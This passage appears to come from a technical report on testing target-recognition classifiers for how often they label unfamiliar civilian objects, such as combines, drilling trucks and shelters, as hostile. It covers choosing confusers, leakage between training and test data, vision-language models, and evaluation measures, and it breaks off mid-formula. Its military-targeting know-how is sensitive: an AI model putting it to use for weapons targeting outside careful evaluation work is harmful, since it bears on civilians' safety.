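### Near and far objects

Testers may pick a confuser that is rarely mistaken for the target. See and colleagues tested people instead of software, asking ten operators, nine of them airmen, to look for a Scud missile launcher in simulated radar images. Each operator judged 1,560 images containing up to three M-548s, which served as confusers. On average, operators reported the launcher in 93 per cent of the images where it was present and in 4 per cent of those where it was absent.

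Adding M-548s did not raise false alarms overall. With two or three in the image, operators took about 0.3 seconds longer to answer, perhaps only because they had more objects to inspect. When they thought a launcher was present, they pointed to an M-548 just 0.5 per cent of the time.

See and colleagues chose the M-548 because the MSTAR database listed it as a confuser for the launcher, but they concluded that it may have looked too different. The launcher is 13 metres long, with eight wheels and a missile on its back, while the M-548 is 6 metres long and runs on tracks. The operators had also seen the M-548 in practice images, so it was not new to them. The two vehicles are harder to tell apart from the front or rear. When the launcher was tail-on and the images were at the finer of two resolutions, false alarms rose with two M-548s but not with three. For future studies, See and colleagues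 suggested the M-520, a wheeled lorry almost 10 metres long.

Researchers call an unfamiliar object "near" if it closely resembles a known class, and "far" if it does not. See and colleagues describe one way to measure resemblance, a "similarity tree" that O'Kane and others built from thermal images of 15 military vehicles. The tree first separates wheeled from tracked vehicles, then divides each group by features such as a gun or a cargo bed. The distance between two vehicles is the number of branching points between them. When 18 tank gunners tried to identify the vehicles, a quarter of their confusions were between vehicles one branching point apart, and fewer than 5 per cent were between vehicles nine apart. The correlation between distance and the rate of confusion was −0.88.

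By this measure, the M-548 is far from the launcher. A drilling truck would be much nearer because it has wheels and a folded mast. Testers can use the tree to justify such choices before they run the classifier.

But a classifier may not confuse the same objects that a tank gunner would. Novak and colleagues' system compared radar images with stored templates of each known vehicle. At a resolution of 0.5 metres, it rejected only 61 of 244 Humvee images and labelled 115 of them as the M113, an armoured carrier. The Humvee has wheels and the M113 has tracks, so the tree would separate them at its first division. In a radar image this coarse, that difference probably matters less than overall size and shape. At 0.3 metres the classifier rejected 187 of the Humvee images, so the Humvee resembled the known vehicles more closely at the coarser resolution. Testers should therefore judge resemblance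 in images from the sensor they are testing, at the ranges where the system will operate.

Objects unlike the training classes are easy to reject, so including many of them in a test can hide poor results on similar ones. At half a metre, Novak and colleagues' classifier rejected 95 per cent of the M35 images but only 25 per cent of the Humvee images. The test had similar numbers of each, so the overall rejection rate was 61 per cent. With nine M35 images for every Humvee image, it would have been 88 per cent. Vaze and colleagues found a similar gap with bird species.

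Far objects, those least like the targets, still belong in the test because the classifier may label some of them hostile, and objects such as grain stores and greenhouses may greatly outnumber drilling trucks. To keep results on far objects from hiding errors on near ones, testers can set the two groups before the test and report a separate rate for each. If they sort the objects afterwards by the classifier's own scores, the "near" group will consist largely of the classifier's errors.

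### Sampling what is present

To estimate how often a classifier would err over a particular district, testers need a sample of the objects there, which held-out classes and chosen confusers don't provide. They might choose map squares at random, record each one with the sensor, and send people to identify the objects on the ground. They can then exclude the types the classifier was trained on and count how many of the remaining civilian objects it labeled hostile.

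Testers draw the objects from a list or survey, called the sampling frame, and the result applies only to what the frame covers. A survey of farmland in August will find combine harvesters in the fields, but by January they may be in sheds. If the system will be used in a war zone, testers will probably have to survey a similar district elsewhere, and the result then applies to the war zone only as far as the two places are alike. Roads in the war zone, for example, may have tents and pallet shelters left by people who have fled, which a survey of the peacetime district would miss.

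Wise and colleagues' test cases include a partial example of field sampling. They ran a detection program over 100 radar scenes of countryside and buildings to pick out anything target-like, which produced 1,160 small images. Of these, 345 showed isolated man-made objects such as small buildings and vehicles, and 310 showed isolated natural objects such as trees and rocks. Most of the rest showed edges of roads, fences and woods, or patches of roof, car park, grass and forest.

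This sample contains only what the detector picked out. That is realistic, because a classifier in use receives only what the detector passes on. However, the resulting rate is a share of detected objects, not of all objects on the ground, and it may change when the developer replaces the detector. The categories are also too broad for an open-set test. A shed and a tractor both count as isolated man-made objects, so testers can't tell which types the sample contains or whether the classifier was trained on them.

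Field samples also tend to miss rare objects. If one object in 2,000 is a drilling truck, a random sample of 1,000 objects has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none. The measured rate may still be accurate for the whole district, since rare objects contribute little to it. But testers who want to know how the system classifies drilling trucks will have to include some deliberately.

### A test matrix for machines and shelters

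Testers can choose confusers systematically by starting from the targets' features and looking for civilian objects that share them. The following matrix shows this for three groups of objects.

| Feature shared with a target | Farm machinery | Lorries with mounted equipment | Improvised structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks under a heavy body | Combine harvester on rubber tracks | – | – |
| Projecting tube, like a gun barrel | Combine with its unloading tube swung out | Fire engine with a water cannon on the roof | Shelter with a stovepipe through the wall |
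| Long load on a chassis, like a missile launcher | Tractor towing irrigation pipes | Drilling truck with its mast folded; crane with its boom stowed | – |
| Raised arm, like a launcher ready to fire | Grain conveyor in its working position | Concrete pump with its arm up; fire engine with its ladder up | Water tank on a timber tower |
| Box with soft outlines, like a vehicle under a net | Trailer under a tarpaulin | Lorry with covered equipment | Shelter of pallets and tarpaulin |

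The rows that matter depend on the classifier. If it has no hostile class for launchers, it is less likely to label a folded mast as hostile, so testers can spend more effort on tracks and tubes. A few objects with none of these features, such as a grain dryer and a greenhouse, make up the far group. The number of object types a test needs depends on the error rate the testers want to demonstrate.

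The testers then vary how each type appears. For a drilling truck, they might use three models, with the mast folded or raised and the pipe rack full or empty. They might photograph each truck from the front, the side, the rear and an oblique angle, at 1, 3 and 5 kilometres, on a road, in a ploughed field and in a crowded yard. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations.

Starting from one standard view and changing one thing at a time takes only 12 images, but it misses the effects of several changes together. Higdon criticised this usual practice in ATR evaluations for that reason in an Air Force thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (2001). If the standard view shows the truck from the side at 1 kilometre, none of the 12 images shows it from the rear at 5 kilometres, where the mast may be hardest to recognise. See and colleagues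 found such a combined effect with their operators, as dense trees in the image did most harm when the launcher was head-on or tail-on.

Higdon recommended a factorial design, which tests combinations of settings, or a fraction of those combinations when the full set is too large. In the drilling-truck example, a balanced selection of 72 images can pair every setting of one factor equally often with every setting of any other. But with so few images, testers may mistake the joint effect of two factors, such as range and view, for the effect of a third. They should add the full set of combinations for any factors they suspect of acting together.

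The choice of background can distort the result even when the objects are well chosen. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* cites an experiment in which Zhou and others trained a network only on the ground around the MSTAR vehicles. It identified the vehicle more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among ten equally common classes. If all the tanks stand on grass and all the drilling trucks on gravel, a classifier may reject the trucks because of the gravel. Testers can check for this by recording targets and civilian objects in the same places, at the same ranges and angles. The same images will also show whether a classifier avoids labelling civilian objects as hostile at 5 kilometres only because it rejects everything at that range.

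Few testers can afford hundreds of radar images of each machine. Flynn and colleagues point out that the cost of collecting radar images limits how many different targets researchers can record, which is one reason they use simulators. Testers could compute radar images from a three-dimensional model of a combine, with its unloading tube at any angle. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* warns that real vehicles may differ considerably from these models. A farmer's combine, for example, may have dents, mud and home-made repairs. Simulation can fill gaps in the matrix, but testers need some real images in each row to check that the classifier treats real and simulated images alike.

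### Vehicles with two uses

Some objects are hard to classify as civilian or military. Armed groups, for example, mount machine guns on ordinary pickups. Testers have to decide the correct label for such cases before they see the classifier's output. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse a hostile label by deciding afterwards that the object was military.

One workable rule is to classify vehicles by what they carry. A pickup with a mounted gun counts as a target, while one that is empty or carrying a water pump or a bundle of pipes counts as civilian. The loaded civilian pickup is a better test than the empty one because it looks more like the armed version. Testers need their own records of what each vehicle carried, since a long-range image may not show it.

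Whether a pickup is unfamiliar depends on the training data. If the classifier has an ordinary pickup class, labeling a pickup hostile is an error on a known type and does not belong in the open-set rate. If the developer trained the classifier only on armed pickups, an unarmed one of the same model is partly familiar. It seems best to group such vehicles separately and report the hostile-label rate both with and without them.

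The same treatment suits bulldozers, which army engineers and builders both use, and former army lorries now in civilian use. Purely military vehicles such as the M-548 are poor substitutes for civilian ones, because a classifier that labels an M-548 as a missile launcher gets the type wrong but still puts a hostile label on a military vehicle.

### Searching for failures

A matrix contains only the resemblances its authors thought of. To find others, testers can run the classifier over a large collection of civilian images and inspect the images that score highest for hostile classes. They can also search actively. For example, a program could turn a simulated combine's unloading tube a few degrees at a time, keeping each change that raises the score for "tank", until the score passes the threshold.

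A successful search proves that a failure exists and shows what it looks like. It does not give a hostile-label rate, because the program looks only for failures. If a search finds that the system labels combines as tanks when the unloading tube points forward, testers still don't know how often farmers leave the tube in that position, or whether other combine models cause the same error. They can answer the second question by photographing several new models with their tubes forward and adding them to the matrix. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety, since a search that started from a different machine might have found a failure.

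Once testers have collected a classifier's errors, they need to find out what the errors have in common. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, September 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, presents a method for speeding this up with vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. The researchers first run the classifier on test images. A vision-language model then converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists. From each list, the researchers subtract the average for the object's class, which should remove most of the information about the object and leave information about its surroundings. A clustering program groups the results, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, describes ten images from each group in up to five words. Testers can then compare the classifier's accuracy across groups.

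The method worked fairly well on photographs of dogs, which Alblas and colleagues chose because such pictures are common on the internet. Their classifier identified the breed in 90 per cent of 887 test images. In one group of 14 images, with cluttered backgrounds and low resolution, it was right only 71 per cent of the time. However, the clustering left 53 per cent of the images ungrouped. In a second experiment, the team added artificial snow, rain, blur and two kinds of obstruction, which cut accuracy to 38 per cent. The method then placed every image in one of three groups, largely by the type of disturbance. Snow and rain shared a group, and so did blur and one of the obstructions.

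The method was less useful on military images. Alblas and colleagues tried it on 289 images of vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine, and the groups largely matched the videos the images came from. The classifier was right only 44 per cent of the time in one group, which came almost entirely from a poor-quality video. The description of that group listed "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" but didn't mention the poor quality. When they combined three military collections, with 2,197 images, most of the 22 groups contained images from a single collection, so a tester would have learned little from the groups beyond where the images came from.

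Alblas and colleagues suggest two reasons: military vehicles are rare in the data used to train vision-language models, and their surroundings vary little within a video, so subtracting the class average may remove part of the surroundings along with the vehicle. Some errors may also have stayed hidden because, for the Ukrainian images, the same vision-language model was both the classifier under test and the tool for grouping its errors, and it may have missed the same details in both roles. Alblas and colleagues conclude that such methods can't yet replace human analysts but could help them decide which errors to examine first.

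The experiments sorted errors on known classes, so they don't show how the method would handle unfamiliar civilian objects. The subtraction step would need rethinking because it removes the object to reveal problems with snow, blur or background, while a tester who wants to know which civilian shapes get labeled hostile needs to keep the object.

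## How can testers know that an object was absent from training?

Before testers call an object unfamiliar, they need evidence that its type was absent from the training data. The classifier's list of classes isn't enough, because a type can appear in the data under another name or in the background of a picture of something else. Many developers also start from a network that someone else trained on a large collection of web images, which may also include the type. Even when the test objects are new, a developer who uses them to adjust the classifier's threshold will report a hostile-label rate that is too low.

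### Familiar objects that look new

Class names can mislead testers. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the MSTAR bulldozer among the training classes only as "D7". A tester who searched the class list for "bulldozer" would find no match and might then choose a bulldozer as an object absent from training.

Broad class names can also make it hard to tell whether an object was in the training data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) compared eight families of public object detectors and listed each family's training data. Six of the families were trained only on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with classes for cars, buses and trucks but none for farm or construction machines. RT-DETR was also trained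 on Objects365, which has classes called "Machinery Vehicle", "Crane" and "Heavy Truck". An excavator probably counts as a "Machinery Vehicle", so RT-DETR has probably been trained on excavators even though no class is called "excavator". YOLO-World was trained partly on 3.3 million captioned web images. Any machine could appear in those, so testers would have to search the captions as well as the class names.

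Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that object detection datasets contain unlabelled objects in the background. During training, a detector normally treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background. If unlabelled excavators often stand behind labelled cars, the detector may learn to ignore excavators, which makes them in-library confusers by accident.

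The classifier may also have seen the ground around a held-out object during training. In the MSTAR images that the question-answering paper used, the training and test images of each type show the same vehicle at the same scene. The bulldozer shares its scene with the T-62 and T-72 tanks and five other types, while the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 share a different one. Classifiers can learn these backgrounds instead of the vehicles, as Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf warn in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020). If testers hold out the bulldozer, the classifier will still have seen tanks on the same ground, which may raise the bulldozer's tank score. If they hold out the three vehicles from the other scene, the classifier may reject them only because the ground is new.

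### Tuning on the test objects

Suppose testers show a classifier one image each of 20 unfamiliar types of civilian machine, using a threshold of 0.7 that the developer set beforehand. Six machines receive a hostile label, with scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.77 and 0.72, so the hostile-label rate is 30 per cent. The developer then looks at the scores, raises the threshold to just above 0.96, and reports a rate of zero on the same 20 machines.

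The rate on new machines is lower than before, but it isn't zero. If another type comes from the same population, each of the 21 types is equally likely to have the highest hostile score. The new type therefore has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5 per cent, of scoring above the threshold. A smaller adjustment also produces a gap. With the threshold just above 0.88, the developer reports 2 in 20, or 10 per cent, while the expected rate on new types is 3 in 21, or 14 per cent. In general, if the threshold is just above the (k + 1)th highest of n scores,

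reported rate = k / n

expected rate on new types = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard correction for this gap when setting thresholds for 37 image models. To let at most 5 per cent of new background images pass, it puts the threshold at the 1,901st lowest of 2,000 scores instead of the 1,900th. The correction hardly matters with that many scores, but with only 20 it puts the threshold at the highest score, so a developer who wants a 5 per cent rate on new types has to let none of the tuning types through. The correction also assumes that the new objects come from the same population as the old ones, so it can't help if the developer tuned on haystacks and the system later encounters excavators.

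The gap grows when developers also use the test objects to choose a rejection method or training settings. For example, a developer might test 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true hostile-label rate of 10 per cent, on 100 unfamiliar types of object. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score about 5 per cent by luck, and the developer may report that figure in good faith. Versions of one classifier tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice luck lowers the best score by less.

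Public benchmarks make this kind of selection easy, because developers can run them as often as they like. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf criticise MSTAR evaluations as unrealistic because everybody knows the training and test images in advance. They also count more than 17 variants of the standard test and more than 33 tests under extended conditions. Developers can therefore choose the test as well as the classifier, which makes their results hard to compare.

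### Keeping the test objects separate

Developers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on known objects alone, for example at the level that accepts 95 per cent of real targets. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) used only known images to choose the settings of a method for rejecting objects that closely resemble a known class. They compared it with other methods at thresholds that rejected the same share of known images. Their method substantially reduced the number of unfamiliar images that the classifier accepted with high confidence in tests on birds, aircraft and a difficult set of everyday photographs.

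If a developer needs unfamiliar objects for tuning, testers can give the developer some types of object and keep others for the final test. They have to divide the objects by type rather than by image, because if one photograph of a combine is in the tuning group and another is in the final test, the developer has tuned on a test object. Keeping all combines in the same group is safer, since different manufacturers' models look much alike. Both groups should also contain objects that resemble targets, because a threshold tuned on greenhouses and grain dryers will probably be too low for excavators.

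Withheld objects become less useful each time testers report a result. A developer who learns that the classifier called the drilling truck a missile launcher will probably train the next version on drilling trucks. Testers can slow this down by reporting only overall rates, but the developer may need the details to fix the error, so it seems best to release them and replace the objects before the next test.

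New collections give stronger protection against exposure during pretraining, the early stage in which a network learns from a large general collection. Liezenga and colleagues tested their detectors on STORE, which contains 3,316 video frames recorded at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. Only the partners in a European defence project have access to it, so no public model was pretrained on it. However, its civilian vehicles are cars and vans, which are common in public training data, so an open-set test would need other objects. A public collection gives weaker protection, because developers can train on it as soon as it appears. For example, *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) released a new set, NEU-171K, with a test designed to limit leakage, but later models may have been trained on it.

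### Models with unknown training data

Alblas and colleagues note that a buyer may know little about how a supplier trained a model. Public test images may also have been part of the model's pretraining. Testers should ask the supplier for the written definition of each class and the data sources used at every stage, including those for any network the supplier started from. Access to the training images is better still, because testers can search them for unlabeled machines.

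If the supplier won't disclose the training data, testers can photograph new objects. A shelter they build from pallets and tarpaulin can't be in any earlier data, although similar shelters might be. They can also take new photographs of machines of a type that already appears in public image collections, matching the angle, distance and image quality of the public images. If the classifier rejects the public images much more reliably than the new ones, the developer may have trained or tuned on the public ones. Similar results on both sets would not prove that the type was absent from training.

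For many objects, testers cannot establish whether the training data included them, and the test record should list their training status as unknown. Testers can still report how often the system labels these objects hostile, and a user who expects to encounter them will want that figure. They should report it separately from the rate for objects known to be absent from training.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a vision-language model?

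CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, learned from captioned web images and converts both images and phrases into lists of numbers. To classify a vehicle, a user types in some class names, and the model picks the name whose list is closest to the image's. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, gave models of this kind the names of 18 types of military vehicle. Without further training, the models identified between 31 and 88.5 per cent of the images correctly, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. The images came from public sources, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

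A model that has learned to recognise a Panzerhaubitze 2000 from the web has almost certainly seen combine harvesters too. Luo and colleagues therefore propose defining "unknown" separately for each model. For an image x of concept a, they calculate the similarity s(x, a) between the image and the phrase "a photo of" followed by the concept's name. They count the concept as recognised if

s(x, a) > τ,

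where the threshold τ is the one they had set for that model on 2,000 ordinary images. They applied this rule to 30,752 images covering more than 550 unusual concepts. No model recognised more than 80 per cent of them, and on a harder subset none reached 60 per cent. Newer models weren't consistently better. On the harder subset, average recognition was 48 per cent for models from 2022, 41 per cent for 2023 and 52 per cent for 2025.

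Testers can apply this definition without the training data, but it doesn't show that an object was absent from training. A concept can fall below the threshold because the model learned it badly, even if it was in the training data. The rule also uses only one name, so a combine could pass the threshold for "combine harvester" and still score higher for "tank".

Miller and colleagues offer a more practical definition, in which an object is open-set if its class isn't on the list of names that the user gives the model. Testers can check this exactly, whatever was in the model's pretraining data. The definition also explains why a broadly trained model can still act as a closed-set classifier. If the list contains only "tank", "armoured carrier" and "lorry", the model compares a combine harvester with those three phrases and returns the closest. It can't answer "combine harvester", even if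 it could identify one with that name on the list.

Miller and colleagues tested how six models label an object when its name is missing from the list of possible labels. They ran the models on 50,000 photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, once with all 1,000 names on the list and once without the right name. Every label was wrong when the right name was missing, but the models often didn't give these labels lower scores. At a threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correct labels, only 46 to 58 per cent of all accepted labels were correct, so roughly 53 to 69 per cent of the photographs whose name was missing still received an accepted label. The test is demanding because a list of 1,000 names contains many close relatives, such as similar breeds of dog. A short list of military vehicles has fewer names that could fit a combine harvester, though "armoured carrier" may fit well enough to be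 accepted.

### Adding "other" and civilian names to the list

A user can add extra names to catch objects outside the target classes. Miller and colleagues tried meaningless strings such as "braxl", and counted an image as rejected if one of these was the closest match. The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 of them. Without them, the models wrongly labelled all photographs whose correct name was missing.

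| Model | Still wrongly labelled when the right name is missing | Accuracy without extra words | Accuracy with extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70% | 62.1% | 57.3% |
| ALIGN | 75% | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| CoCa | 69% | 63.4% | 58.2% |
| ImageBind | 46% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| SigLIP | 52% | 75.7% | 69.0% |
| LanguageBind | 42% | 78.5% | 69.1% |

The extra words caught between a quarter and more than half of the errors but lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points. With CLIP and ALIGN, they mostly caught low-scoring errors that a threshold would have removed anyway. With ImageBind, they also caught some confident errors. Replacing the words with random lists of numbers could lead to far more rejections. This cut SigLIP's errors to under 5 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 21 per cent because it also rejected most familiar objects.

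Real names worked less well. When Miller and colleagues added the names of further object classes, accuracy fell and the scores became worse at separating right labels from wrong ones. They concluded that listing every noun in the language is probably not a solution. This doesn't settle the question for target recognition, because their measure counts every wrong name as an error, while a combine labeled "tractor" has not received a hostile label. Adding civilian names could lower the hostile-label rate even as overall accuracy falls. It could also cause the model to label some tanks "excavator", so testers would have to measure both effects.

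Information about the test objects can also leak through the choice of civilian names. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, sorts rejection methods partly by whether they use the names of the unfamiliar classes. A developer who knows that the test includes a drilling truck can add "drilling truck" to the list of names without collecting any images. The developer should therefore finalize the list before learning what the test objects are. *QueryAdapter* (2025) takes its extra names from automatic captions of objects seen earlier, keeping the most common ones. For target recognition, captions from a survey of the area of use could supply such a list, but it would omit rare machines.

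Most of these results come from clear photographs of everyday things. *COOkeD* (2025) warns that researchers usually test rejection methods of this kind "within CLIP's comfort zone". Thermal images of machines at long range are further from what CLIP learned, so extra names may work differently on them.

### Models that can answer "none of the above"

Chat models such as GPT-4o accept images and answer in words, so a user can offer them "none of the above" as an option. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL_2.5-8B. They showed the models photographs of birds and dogs, removed the right answer, and left three similar species or breeds plus "none of the above". When the options were species or breed names, the models chose "none of the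 above" only 11 to 33 per cent of the time. When the other options were unrelated to the picture, they chose it every time. By analogy, such a model might reliably choose "none of the above" for a greenhouse but call a tracked excavator a tank. Larger models may do better, but the researchers ran this part of the study only on these two.

Adding a "none of the above" option when the right answer was still listed lowered accuracy by about 1 point at most for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 6 to 9 points for InternVL_2.5-8B. When the photographs were heavily blurred, InternVL_2.5-8B chose "none of the above" for 85 to 97 per cent of them even though the right answer was listed, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 5 to 10 per cent. Testers would therefore need to check that a model like InternVL_2.5-8B still accepts blurred targets.

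The wording of the options also matters. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that models tend to choose longer answers, and that accuracy fell by 2 to 38 points when the right answer was shorter than the others. The MSTAR question-answering paper describes one target as "a tracked amphibious self-propelled howitzer artillery". If every target on a list has a description that long and the only alternative is "other", the difference in length may bias the model towards a hostile label. Testers can check for this by repeating the test with options of equal length.

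Other studies found that an extra option is not enough. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) reports that models often fail to return "None" when no label fits, possibly because their developers trained them to be cooperative assistants. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models judged whether an object was present in a picture, and offering "Unknown" didn't fundamentally change their behaviour.

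In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to label vehicles, either freely or from a list of known labels plus "novel". They reported accuracy, but not how often the models answered "novel" or gave a civilian vehicle a military name. They also used the models' test answers to decide which free answers were correct. For each type of vehicle, they counted the model's most common word as the correct label. A model that called most armoured carriers "tank" could therefore have scored well.

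Paired questions can show whether a model misidentifies an object because it can't recognise it or because the right name is missing from the list of options. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) introduced a test of whether models detect that the right answer is missing. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a paired score that gives a model credit only if it answers correctly when the right option is present and declines to answer when it is absent. Testers could show a model each combine twice, with and without "combine harvester" on the list. If the model answers correctly with the name on the list but says "armoured carrier" without it, it can already recognise combines. Adding the name would then prevent the error for combines, but not for a drilling truck whose name is still missing.

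## Which measures show how often unfamiliar objects are labelled hostile?

Suppose testers show a classifier 1,000 images of 20 types of civilian object that were absent from its training data. The classifier rejects 700 of the images, gives 180 a civilian label such as "lorry", and gives 120 a hostile label such as "tank". The standard measures of open-set recognition count all 300 labels as errors. The hostile-label rate counts only the 120 hostile labels, so it is 12 per cent.

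The two measures can rank classifiers differently. If a second classifier rejects 850 of the same 1,000 images, labels 10 civilian and labels 140 hostile, its error rate by the standard count is 15 per cent, half the first classifier's 30 per cent, but its hostile-label rate is higher, at 14 per cent.

Most researchers report only the standard measures, so a reader who wants to know how often unfamiliar objects are labelled hostile has to work out what each measure counts and leaves out.

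### Which outcome is "positive"?

Many of these measures use the terms "true positive" and "false positive", but researchers differ on which class they count as positive. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, treat the known classes as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar object that the classifier accepts as known. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of tests on medical images, treats the unfamiliar images as positive. A "false positive rate of 5 per cent" could therefore mean that a classifier accepts 5 per cent of unfamiliar objects, such as harvesters, or rejects 5 per cent of known ones, such as tanks.

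Even a single paper can mix the two conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* also reports the false positive rate at the point where the system correctly accepts 95 per cent of the known images. If false positives were known images that the system had wrongly flagged, this rate would always be 5 per cent, so they must be unfamiliar images that the system accepted. It is safest to avoid the word "positive" and write "false acceptance" for an unfamiliar object that gets any known label.

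### AUROC and false acceptance

Both measures start from a score s(x) that should be higher for familiar objects, such as the largest softmax score or the largest logit. AUROC is

AUROC = P(s(known object) > s(unfamiliar object)),

with ties counting as half. To calculate it, testers pair every known image with every unfamiliar one and find the share of pairs in which the known image scores higher. They don't need to choose a threshold. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) adds that the result does not depend on the ratio of known to new images in the test, but also that it ignores which class the model goes on to name. A harvester with a high score lowers the AUROC by the same amount whether its label is "lorry" or "tank".

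False acceptance at a fixed acceptance of known objects does involve a threshold. If t₉₀ is the threshold that accepts 90 per cent of known images,

FA₉₀ = (unfamiliar images with s(x) ≥ t₉₀) / (all unfamiliar images).

Many papers use 95 per cent instead of 90. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) found that a high AUROC can accompany a high rate of false acceptance. Kargın collected 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze dwarves from the Polish city of Wrocław, which has several hundred of these statues, many in series that share one style. Kargın then used general-purpose image models to match each photograph to the most similar of the others. To make a statue unknown, Kargın removed all its other photographs from the collection, so any name the system gave was wrong.

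The first score in the table is the similarity to the best match. The second is how much that similarity exceeds the similarity to the best match from any other statue, which is small when two statues fit about equally well.

| Model | AUROC, similarity | Unknown statues accepted | AUROC, margin | Unknown statues accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.896 | 38.3% | 0.927 | 19.6% |
| CLIP | 0.806 | 67.4% | 0.852 | 59.1% |
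| DINOv3 | 0.926 | 21.6% | 0.959 | 7.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.877 | 43.8% | 0.916 | 27.7% |

At a threshold that accepted 90 per cent of known statues, DINOv2 accepted more than a third of the unknown ones, although its AUROC was close to 0.9. DINOv3 accepted about one in five. The margin score improved results for all four models.

The two measures can diverge because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Suppose that, among 100 images of tanks and 100 of harvesters, 11 tanks score below every harvester and the other 89 score above every harvester. The tank scores higher in 89 per cent of tank-harvester pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. But a threshold that accepts 90 tanks must be low enough to accept at least one of the 11 low-scoring tanks, so it also accepts all 100 harvesters, a false acceptance rate of 100 per cent. If instead 89 harvesters score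 below every tank and 11 score above every tank, the AUROC is still 0.89, but a threshold that accepts 90 tanks accepts only 11 harvesters, a false acceptance rate of 11 per cent.

False acceptance doesn't distinguish between labels either, and the 90 per cent of known images that the system accepts may include some with the wrong label. Kargın therefore warns that the figure does not show that a system is fit for use. The known images can also be too easy. Many of the dwarf photographs had a close match by the same photographer, and when Kargın withheld those matches, DINOv2's AUROC for similarity fell from 0.896 to 0.798.

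The results also depend on how the threshold is set. Researchers often set t₉₀ using the known images in the test, which guarantees that the system accepts 90 per cent of them. A user has to set the threshold beforehand on other images, so the system may accept more or less than 90 per cent of the known images it then receives. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, reports the results from these two methods under different names. An open-set test of a finished target classifier should use the threshold the classifier will have in service.

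### Measures that also check the names of known objects

Dhamija and colleagues proposed a curve that combines naming and rejection, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. For each threshold t, it plots two quantities against each other:

correct classification rate, CCR(t) = (known images with the right label and a score above t) / (all known images)

false positive rate, FPR(t) = (unfamiliar images with any known label and a score of at least t) / (all unfamiliar images).

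At the lowest threshold, the classifier rejects nothing, so the correct classification rate (CCR) equals its ordinary accuracy. As the threshold rises, the CCR and the false acceptance rate both fall. The curve shows the share of known objects the classifier still labels correctly at each false acceptance rate.

Two networks with similar results at one point on the curve can differ so much at lower false positive rates that only one is usable. Dhamija and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and tested them with about 10,000 characters from the Devanagari script. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, an ordinary network with a softmax threshold correctly named 90 per cent of the digits. At 1 per cent it named 8 per cent of them, and at 0.1 per cent it named none. A network trained with Objectosphere loss, which uses in-library confusers, named 98, 97 and 91 per cent at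 the same three rates.

Measuring performance at very low false positive rates requires many unfamiliar test images. Dhamija and colleagues gave no result at a rate of 0.01 per cent for one test set because it had only 4,500 unfamiliar images, so a single false positive would give a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

The OSCR curve was designed partly because an earlier method, plotting accuracy against the classifier's confidence, can make a classifier look better after a meaningless change. In one test, squaring all of a classifier's scores left the images in the same order, so the classifier could make exactly the same decisions with an adjusted threshold. The squared version still looked better on the older plot, but the two versions had identical OSCR curves.

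Researchers often reduce the curve to one number. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports the CCR at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, while *GHOST* (2025) reports the lowest false positive rate at which a classifier maintains a set accuracy, either overall or for each class. Others report the area under the curve. Van den Bergh and colleagues explain that this area can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on known classes. A developer can therefore increase it by training the classifier to tell similar tanks apart, even if the classifier rejects no more harvesters than before.

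The curve plots the correct classification rate against the false positive rate, and neither rate measures how often objects are labelled hostile. The false positive rate counts harvesters labelled "lorry", although that label is not hostile. The correct classification rate leaves out a tank labelled "armoured carrier", even though the label is hostile and the tank is a military vehicle.

Open-set accuracy combines the two goals in a single figure. Van den Bergh and colleagues use a version called operational open-set accuracy:

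OOSA = α·CCR(t*) + (1 − α)·URR(t*),

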